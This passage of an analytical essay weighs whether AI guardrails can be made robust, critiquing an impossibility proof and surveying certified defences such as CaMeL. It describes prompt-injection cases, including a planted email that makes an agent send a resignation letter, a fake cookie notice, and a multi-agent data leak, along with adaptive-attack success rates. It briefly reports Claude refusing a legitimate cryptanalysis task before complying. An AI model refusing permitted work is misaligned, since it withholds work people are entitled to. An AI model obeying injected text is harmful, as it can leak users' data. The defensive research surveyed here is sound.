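4. This program contains the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of it stays the same for every n. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
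5. If the program ever output x, an algorithm shorter than n would have output x, and the statement would be false. The program can therefore never find a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

Some true statements about blocked prompts have no proof acceptable to the checker. Vassilev concludes from this that, whatever rules an AI system has, some adversarial prompts will evade them. NIST announced the same conclusion.

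That conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the prompt's *complexity*, meaning the length of the shortest algorithm that outputs it, not about whether the prompt is harmful. Moreover, the policy already blocks this prompt. Suppose the publisher's filter blocks every message containing the word "murderer", and a reader sends that word followed by a million random letters. It may be impossible to prove that no short algorithm outputs this message, but the filter only has to find that one word to block it.

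The proof uses the statement about complexity, even though Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check before the proof, that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable. A proof about that statement would at least concern the filter's task.

Vassilev told NIST that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts", but a single rule that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. Every step of the proof applies to this rule, yet it blocks infinitely many prompts, including some whose complexity nobody can prove. Even if Vassilev meant only useful systems, usefulness plays no part in the proof, so it cannot show that useful systems are any different.

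Another difficulty is that the search program has to list the blocked prompts. If these are the prompts that the filter actually blocks, the program can run the filter to find them, but then the proof is not about prompts that get past it. If they are all the prompts that the filter *ought* to block, the program needs a perfect way to recognise them, so the proof assumes the existence of the perfect guardrail it is supposed to rule out.

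### The version for prompts of limited length

Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Vassilev covers these systems in a separate proof with two cases.

In one case, every blocked prompt has an algorithm of length n or less that outputs it, so the statement about complexity is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not accept the statement. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker cannot accept, and a good checker should reject a false one.

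In the other case, the statement is true for at least one blocked prompt, and Vassilev repeats the argument with the search program. This requires the program to be shorter than n. If there are infinitely many prompts, n can be as large as necessary, but a maximum prompt length limits n, because an algorithm can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt is much more complex than it is long.

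To list the blocked prompts, the search program would normally have to contain the filter. Llama Guard's 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 128 billion bits, while a million-token prompt, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, has about 32 million. Unless someone could compress the filter about 4,000-fold, the program would be longer than any possible prompt and the contradiction would never arise.

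No such theorem can hold for every guardrail. If the number of prompts is finite and each has a correct decision, a finite table could list all of those decisions. Nobody could build that table, but it shows that a perfect guardrail is logically possible. Vassilev points out that real policies have far fewer rules than there are prompts. But one rule can cover a vast number of prompts, as the ban on the word "murderer" does.

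### Security advice without the theorem

NIST also gives a more practical reason for its pessimism, which is that people can phrase the same request in almost limitless ways, giving attackers many chances to hide what they want. This is a good reason to expect a fixed list of rules to miss something, but it is not a proof, because a better rule might recognise the request in all its forms.

The tests by AISI and Google are reason enough, even without a theorem, to follow NIST's advice to keep red teams at work, update guardrails and prepare for breaches. Vassilev adds that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. A company that patched its guardrails once and then stopped looking for weaknesses would be taking a serious risk even if a perfect guardrail were possible.

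## Defences that come with a guarantee

Researchers have built several *certified defences*, each with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Whether such a proof refutes a claim of unsolvability depends on how wide the limit is and how useful the protected system remains.

### Voting over noisy copies

For image classifiers, the best-known certified defence is *randomised smoothing*. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier into a certified one. A program makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, and has the classifier label every copy. It then outputs the most common label.

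An attacker who alters the photograph shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the noise is large compared with the shift, the copies as a group hardly change, so the vote hardly changes either. Suppose the winning label gets a share pA of the votes, the runner-up gets pB, and the noise has standard deviation s. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every alteration shorter than

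R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the *certified radius*, a straight-line distance measured with each colour value scaled to between 0 and 1. Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in the theorems about concentration of measure. If s is 0.5, and 90% of the copies get the label "cat" and 10% get "dog", the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker who moves the photograph by 0.5 can cut the share labelled "cat" to no less than 61%, and must move it by at least 0.64 to cut that share to 50%, where "dog" might win.

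The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so full access to its parameters does not help an attacker get around the guarantee. Hidden gradients, which misled many testers, do not affect the proof either. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the vote shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

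Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The team's results on ImageNet were:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes 1,000 colour values by 8 out of 255 each. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the standard ImageNet test lets the attacker change every one of them by 4. That is a distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues made a large improvement at a radius of only 0.5, raising the 49% to 71% by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise before classification.

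Larger radii need more noise. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the certified radius would be only about 3.8 times s. A radius of 6.1 would therefore need an s of about 1.6, while the whole range from black to white is 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A guarantee at the level of the standard test would therefore have to use more information about the classifier, or be designed for a cap on the change to each colour value instead of for straight-line distance.

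Researchers can use randomised smoothing to prove some robustness for classifiers of full-sized photographs, though this does not settle whether they can prove enough. The guarantee covers only small overall changes to the pixel values, so it does not apply to an attacker who rotates the photograph or puts a sticker on the object in it.

### Separating commands from data

Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so the nearest thing to a certified defence against prompt injection comes from ordinary computer security. Suppose the publisher's website lets readers search for a novel by title. If the site is carelessly written, it pastes whatever the reader types into a command in SQL, a language for controlling databases. An attacker can then use a technique called SQL injection, typing something that the database will treat as a further command, and might get the customer list.

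*Parameterised queries* work much better than trying to filter out suspicious searches, because nobody has to recognise the attack. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the books whose title is ___". The database works out the structure of the command first and uses the reader's text only to fill the blank. If the text contains a command, the database looks for a book with that title and finds none.

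David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that other flaws that let data act as commands were fixed in a similar way, by structural defences after detection had failed.

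A language model has no built-in boundary of this kind, so it looks much harder to build an equivalent of the parameterised query inside one. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor extra training reliably makes current models separate instructions from data.

In his December 2025 post, David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

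OpenAI gave a similar warning the same month about a browser agent that may read emails, shared documents, forums and any web page. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

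Both arguments concern a model that reads untrusted text and then decides what to do. They do not rule out a system in which the model that makes the decisions never reads that text. David C himself recommends enforcing limits on the system's actions from outside the model, and cites a design from Google and ETH Zurich that does this.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues described that design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a proposal from 2023 by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited. CaMeL works as follows:

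1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program and operates the tools. The privileged model does not see what the tools return.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
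4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It might send a document to a known address without asking, but ask the user about an unknown one.

If the attacker's text includes an instruction to forward every email, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. Willison's original proposal had this weakness. CaMeL deals with it by labelling the address as coming from an untrusted source, so the interpreter can require permission before using it.

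CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program. If the policies are right, the text also cannot make the program send data anywhere the policies forbid. Neither guarantee depends on a model resisting the attack.

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The agent with CaMeL used just under three times as much text as the undefended one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

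Those attacks were static, and Nasr and colleagues left designs like CaMeL out of their adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included CaMeL, using an attack program that rewrote its injections based only on whether earlier ones had worked. With a GPT-4o-mini agent, the program raised the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard from zero to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall. It does not judge how a text is worded, so rewording an injection does not help the attacker as long as the policies are correct. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence did.

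Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to about 26%. The team, which builds security tools for agents, tested only one small model and one hand-written attack. They warn that a stronger attack might succeed.

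### Tasks that CaMeL cannot do

CaMeL has to plan every action before it reads anything. This suits AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. But many ordinary tasks do require such changes. For example, the agent may have to log in before it can check out at an online shop, or enter a code that a website emails to it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the four main models tested, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks, so an agent that did nothing would have got the same scores. Undefended GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks.

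DRIFT lets the agent change its plan after a check by another model. With three of the models, it completed 30% to 37% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 1% to 3% of the time. These attacks were static, and Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT. For now, developers seem to give up part of the guarantee when they let an agent change its plan.

The difficulty is greatest when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The user wants the agent to obey the page, so separating commands from data does not reveal which items an attacker added. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks and 43% to 64% of the time on more specific ones. CaMeL prompts the user to approve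 the action. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem for defences outside the model.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. The labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance if an attacker persuades the user to paste malicious text into the request.

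CaMeL's designers exclude some attacks from its guarantee. If an edited document causes the assistant to write a misleading summary, CaMeL does not intervene, because the assistant takes no forbidden action. The designers also demonstrated indirect ways to leak information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal analysis of such systems, identifies a case in which a program acts only if some condition holds. If it does not act, an observer can infer that the condition was false. CaMeL does not label that information, though each such leak reveals only a yes or a no.

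### Successors to CaMeL

Several teams extended the design in 2026. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. On a standard set of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

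The attacker still could not add a step to the plan, but could influence which branch the agent took. The plan included closing cookie notices, so when the team put a fake one inside an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The usual policies are little help here, because a click can do almost anything, depending on where it lands.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantee fails when protected agents give each other work. In the experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent, and both correctly treated the text as untrusted. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules,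 an instruction hidden in the database caused the third agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

The team repaired this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On the team's multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The repair made the agents less useful, but more capable models lost less usefulness. If that trend continues, some of the loss of usefulness from these designs is due to models not yet being good enough at planning, and that part will shrink as models improve.

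Other successors try to make the policies stronger or less restrictive. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the privileged model's whole program before it runs. A company might require that an agent never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If any path through the program breaks that rule, the checker returns the path and the model tries to repair the program.

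ROPE tracks where values come from and allows a sensitive action only if its details trace back to the user. In the AutoDojo tests, it reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any category of task. ROPE's designers helped develop AutoDojo and ran these tests themselves, so independent attacks would be better evidence.

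These designs show that a defence can stop prompt injection from adding actions to a useful agent's plan, at least for tasks that the agent can plan in advance. They have not yet shown this for an assistant that takes its instructions from whatever it reads.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

CaMeL protects a user from outsiders but does nothing about a user who wants the model's help to cause harm. That user can easily strip the filters and refusals from an open-weight model, so a safeguard for such a model has to be built into the parameters and resist removal.

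One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a jailbreak cannot make a model reveal what it has never learned and cannot work out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about the filtered subjects than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on unrelated ones.

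The team then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. Such attacks have usually defeated safeguards added after a model's main training within a few dozen steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. This shows that the attack requires a lot of text and computing power, but it doesn't prove that the defence would hold against an attacker with more of both. The models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

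The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering took away only 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points the new model would otherwise have gained.

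The two results probably differ because their subjects do. A model can work out much of hacking from a general understanding of how software works, which its developers want it to have, but it is less likely to work out an obscure fact about a virus. AISI's observation that cybersecurity is hard to defend seems to apply to training data as well as filters.

Moonshot published the model's parameters in November, so it cannot undo the release if 81% turns out to be too much.

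### Proofs about software

Software engineers have the most experience with guarantees. In *formal verification*, they write an exact description of what a program should do and prove that the code matches it, with a computer checking every step. Unlike a test, such a proof can cover every possible input. The operating-system core seL4 is a famous example. Its proof took about 20 person-years, and the effort required is one reason so little software is formally verified.

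AI is greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, though in some cases it first had to fix bugs. One proof shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time.

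A proof can rule out memory errors for the programs and inputs it covers, provided that its assumptions hold. Attackers have used such errors to break into software for decades, but that record does not show that the errors are impossible to prevent in those cases.

The Spectre attack on seL4 shows how that condition can fail. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Data in the cache is faster to read than data in main memory, so an attacker can time reads to work out secrets that the processor accessed by mistake. The seL4 proof did not rule this out because it covered only what programs can read from storage.

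*SoK* (Böhme, 2024), a survey of security guarantees, collects other cases. Researchers found that CompCert, a verified program for translating source code into machine code, relied on a false axiom. Others attacked two "provably secure" designs for small devices after finding seven things an attacker could do that the proofs left out. All of these attacks exploited a difference between the real system and the proof's description of it, rather than a mistake in the proof's logic. The job-applications attack similarly exploited CaMeL's assumption that requests come from a trusted user.

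### Specifying harm

A proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen. "This program does not corrupt memory" can be stated exactly as "this program never reads or writes outside its own memory." Every run either breaks this rule or does not, regardless of who is using the program or why.

"This model does not assist harm" is a very different claim, because whether an answer assists harm depends on what the reader already knows, what else they can get and what they plan to do. An explanation of how a lock works helps a locksmith and a burglar equally. The effect may also depend on answers the reader got from other systems, as in a mosaic prompt.

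Even ordinary software has requirements that nobody thinks to write down. Böhme describes a flaw in Google's Pixel phones that let people recover what the owner had cropped out of a screenshot, such as a credit card number. A proof that the phone displayed the cropped picture correctly would not have revealed the flaw, because it would not have covered the unwritten requirement that cropping also destroy the rest of the picture.

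Developers can replace a vague goal with an exact one, but the guarantee then applies only to the exact goal. Randomised smoothing, for example, replaces "looks the same to a person" with a distance between lists of numbers. The filter for the word "purple" enforces its rule perfectly but would let through a description of the colour of ripe aubergines.

Exact rules are easiest to write for actions. A system like CaMeL can enforce the rule "The assistant never emails an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the company" because it specifies a file, an action and a list of people. The publisher's other rule, that the chatbot must not give away the murderer, is harder to state exactly because it depends on what a reader can work out, and a clever reader may identify the murderer from the muddy boots alone.

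## Other problems that long resisted solution

Mathematicians, engineers and cryptographers have also had long runs of failure. Some ended when someone proved the goal impossible, and others when someone reached it, sometimes after changing it slightly. Several showed signs of the outcome beforehand.

### Trisecting angles and perpetual motion

For some two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Each step with these tools amounts to solving, at most, a quadratic equation. A series of such steps can produce a solution to a cubic equation with whole-number coefficients only if some fraction or whole number also solves that equation. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees means constructing x = cos 20°, which satisfies

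8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No fraction or whole number solves this equation, so no series of steps, however long, can trisect the angle. The proof covers constructions that nobody has tried, but only those that use these two tools. The ancient Greeks knew how to trisect any angle using a ruler with two marks on it.

On 3 May 1775, long before Wantzel's proof, the French Royal Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, the task of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, writes that the ban also covered angle trisection and perpetual motion. Nobody had yet proved any of the three impossible. Physicists established the general law of energy conservation, which rules out perpetual motion, in the 1840s, and Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared.

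The Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686, but most of their authors knew little mathematics. The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet who served the Duke of Orléans and believed that the square root of a number is an eighth of it. In 1740 the Jesuit mathematician Louis Bertrand Castel remarked that real geometers did not look for a solution, and that those who did barely knew Euclid. Such people would have failed even if a construction existed, so their failures were almost no evidence about whether one did, whereas the failure of as many serious, independent attempts would have been strong evidence that none exists.

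The academicians had better reasons to be pessimistic. They cited proofs by Gregory and Newton that a more general version of the problem was impossible, and Johann Heinrich Lambert had recently proved that π is not a fraction. They also distinguished strong suspicion from proof. According to a remark in the Academy's proceedings for 1701, geometers would have declared the problem impossible long before if they had been willing to settle for likelihood.

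The ban was a reasonable decision about how to spend the Academy's time. Seventy years of experience had shown that the next paper would almost certainly be wrong and that its author would probably not accept the correction. Both would have been true even if a construction existed. A company can likewise stop reviewing jailbreak filters from inventors who never test them, without concluding that no filter can work.

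Nobody can prove a law of nature as Wantzel proved his theorem. Physicists believe that perpetual motion machines are impossible because energy conservation has made a vast number of correct predictions, such as how much a falling weight will warm the water it stirs. Even before the law was established, the impossibility of perpetual motion was a useful assumption. Simon Stevin used it in 1586 to work out the forces on a slope, and Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to find a limit on the efficiency of steam engines. A list of failed machines could not have provided this kind of support. The claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable would gain such support if it correctly predicted how untested systems would fail. Wolf and colleagues took a small step towards this with a formula that roughly matched the number of sentences needed to change Llama 2's behaviour.

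### Program obfuscation

A company may want to sell a program without letting buyers find out how it works. An obfuscator rewrites the program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can meet the strictest version of this goal for every program. That version requires the rewritten code to be a "virtual black box", meaning that it reveals nothing a person could not learn just by sending inputs to the program and reading its outputs.

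The proof uses a program designed to be impossible to hide. The program contains a secret password and a secret reply, and it does two things:

- If it receives the password, it gives the secret reply.
- If it receives another program, it runs that program on the password. If the secret reply comes out, it reveals all its secrets.

Someone who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing the password or of writing a program that passes the test. But someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself. The copy passes the test because it responds correctly to the password, and the program then reveals everything. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled program still has to behave like the original. Barak and colleagues also designed encryption and signature schemes that no obfuscator can hide, and proved that letting the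 obfuscator make occasional errors does not solve the problem.

They also proposed a weaker goal, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Suppose two programs have the same size and always give the same output for the same input. For example, one might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while the other uses a formula. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one was obfuscated. The trick from the proof doesn't work here, because both programs would reveal the same secrets.

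There was also reason to think this goal was not impossible in the same way. An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all programs in a fixed order and output the first one that does the same job as the original. It would then give the same output for any two equivalent programs. This method is far too slow to use, but it shows that any obstacle has to do with speed.

Researchers published the first serious candidate for a fast method in 2013. According to *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020), each candidate was secure only if some new mathematical problem was hard to solve, and attackers showed that several of these problems were not hard. The paper cites a dozen works on such attacks and calls the process "tortuous". Many of the early candidates relied on the same new mathematical tool, so their failures were far from independent.

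Someone who only counted broken candidates would have missed the progress. By 2020, several papers had shown that three well-studied assumptions and one missing component would be enough to build an obfuscator. Jain and colleagues built that component from a fourth well-studied assumption, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. It holds that recovering a secret from many equations is hard when a few of them contain errors. The errors hide the secret, but they are few enough that the obfuscator can prepare corrections in advance.

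The result depends on assumptions that nobody has proved, and a large quantum computer could break one of them. The 2020 construction was also far too slow for practical use. Still, after years in which attackers kept breaking earlier constructions, the result gave cryptographers good reason to believe that the weaker goal is achievable.

The 2001 theorem still holds, but cryptographers worked around it by pursuing a weaker form of obfuscation, which turned out to be enough for a wide range of uses. CaMeL is a similar compromise because it protects an agent's plan instead of the model that reads untrusted text.

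### Virus detection and agreement between computers

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, a pioneer of computer virus research, proved that no detector can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, an attacker could mount an adaptive attack by writing a program that runs the detector on its own code. The program would do nothing if the detector labeled it a virus and copy itself into other programs if the detector labeled it safe, so the detector would be wrong either way.

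Like Rice's theorem, this proof does not rule out a detector that sometimes blocks harmless programs. A phone can refuse apps from unapproved developers and keep each app from accessing the others' files. Cohen pointed out that viruses cannot spread between programs that share nothing. Companies combine such limits with scanners and frequent updates. Viruses still do a lot of damage, partly because their writers can test them against popular scanners before releasing them. Even so, most people can use a computer safely most of the time.

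A different impossibility theorem applies when several computers have to agree. Suppose the publisher keeps its orders on three computers, which must agree on who bought the last signed copy of a novel. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision if one computer may crash and messages may take any length of time to arrive. A computer that receives nothing from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is slow. It may wait forever for a message, but if it goes ahead without one, the other computer may already have chosen a different buyer. For every procedure that avoids such conflicts, some order of messages keeps the computers undecided forever.

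Engineers get around the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Some procedures let the computers flip coins when they cannot agree, so the chance that they remain undecided shrinks with each round. If each round had a 50% chance of producing a decision, that chance would be less than one in a million after 20 rounds. Other procedures, such as Paxos and Raft, assume that the network will eventually deliver messages within some time limit. They never let two computers settle on different buyers, even during a network failure, but the decision may have to wait until the network recovers. Large online services rely on these procedures.

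The theorem about agreement causes less trouble in practice than Cohen's, because networks rarely deliver messages in exactly the wrong order for long, but virus writers deliberately look for the cases that a detector gets wrong. People who write jailbreaks and prompt injections do the same, so a developer cannot ignore a bad case just because it would rarely happen by accident.

### The HAWK signature scheme

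A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A large quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today, so NIST has been choosing replacements. NIST (2024) published its first three quantum-resistant standards, two of them for signatures, while a competition for additional signature schemes was under way. HAWK, an unusually efficient entry, had survived two years of expert review when NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed it among the remaining schemes in May 2026.

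In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), who wrote up the attack, proved that a hidden symmetry lets the attacker search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. This greatly reduces the work, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

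The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers had provided as a target, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes under four hours on a large server. The versions meant for real use were still impractical to break, but the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. Doubling its parameters would have restored the lost security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

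HAWK's two years of survival offered limited reassurance because its security depended on a fairly new mathematical problem. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore "a completely new direction". A post in the NIST mailing list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

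There had also been more specific warnings. In 2024 researchers found a symmetry that broke HAWK's main assumption in its original form, so the designers had to amend it. van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that a further symmetry, of the kind Claude later found, would halve HAWK's security, though they expressed confidence in the amended assumption. Two copies of Claude looked into the key idea, one of which rejected it as infeasible while the other made it work.

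The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

Claude also attacked AES, an encryption standard since 2001. At first it refused the task on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After more prompting, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But this attack works only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attacker must choose about 2^105 messages and have them encrypted. Far more people have tried to break AES than HAWK, and they have published how many rounds each attack gets through, so anyone can see how much safety margin is left. That margin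 is more informative than the number of years without a break.

HAWK's failure did not show that quantum-resistant signatures in general are insecure. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. According to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), the nine candidates came from four mathematical families, and HAWK was the only one based on lattices. The other eight therefore did not share its weakness.

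Schemes that rely on the same assumption can still be broken by the same attack. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which are the basis of several NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of two of these standards. But the group expects the attack to be improved. It advises organisations to keep switching to quantum-resistant cryptography and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

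Older cryptography had hidden flaws too. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the flaws have always existed and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

### Problems that AI settled in 2026

In 2026 AI systems also settled several famous mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades.

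In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving a huge range of other difficult problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

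In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The permanent is a number defined for any square table of numbers. The proofs show that no series of additions and multiplications can compute it if the length of the series grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Aaronson also discusses the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

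In December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* describes in an article that month. The problem is whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, as spinning a globe keeps its axis in place. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

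The table lists two other results from 2026. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as CIRG mentions, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

| Problem | What people had failed to find | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | A fast method that beats the standard approximations | No, unless P = NP |
| VP versus VNP | A short calculation of the permanent | No |
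| Exponential Time Hypothesis | A much faster method for a basic type of logic problem | Yes |
| Invariant subspace problem | An operation that keeps no smaller part of the space within itself | Yes |
| Jacobian conjecture | A counterexample | Yes |

(P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few experts believe.)

In two of these cases, people failed because what they were looking for did not exist, while in the other three it existed and they had missed it. Many computer scientists had assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, largely because nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it.

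Years of failed attempts by experts therefore mainly show how hard a problem is for people using the methods they had. Failures that share those methods are not independent in the Bayesian calculation, and an AI system that searches differently may have a much better chance of success. This weakens the case that AI defences are impossible, because much of the evidence comes from human researchers who failed to build good ones. It equally weakens the case for trusting a defence because human experts have failed to break it.

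Attackers may benefit first, because a successful attack is easy to check if it can be run. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a working key. The AES attack cannot be run in full, and although Claude found it in about a week, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A new defence can be even harder to check, because testing cannot prove that it works. AI can supply a proof that a computer checks when the goal is exact, as both companies did for VP and VNP, but the goal of stopping a chatbot from assisting harm is not exact enough for such a proof.

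### Cases chosen with hindsight

All these cases were chosen after their endings were known. A writer could encourage defenders by citing only obfuscation, or discourage them by citing only perpetual motion. Histories also tend to leave out problems that people quietly gave up on. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate what share of long-unsolved security problems are unsolvable.

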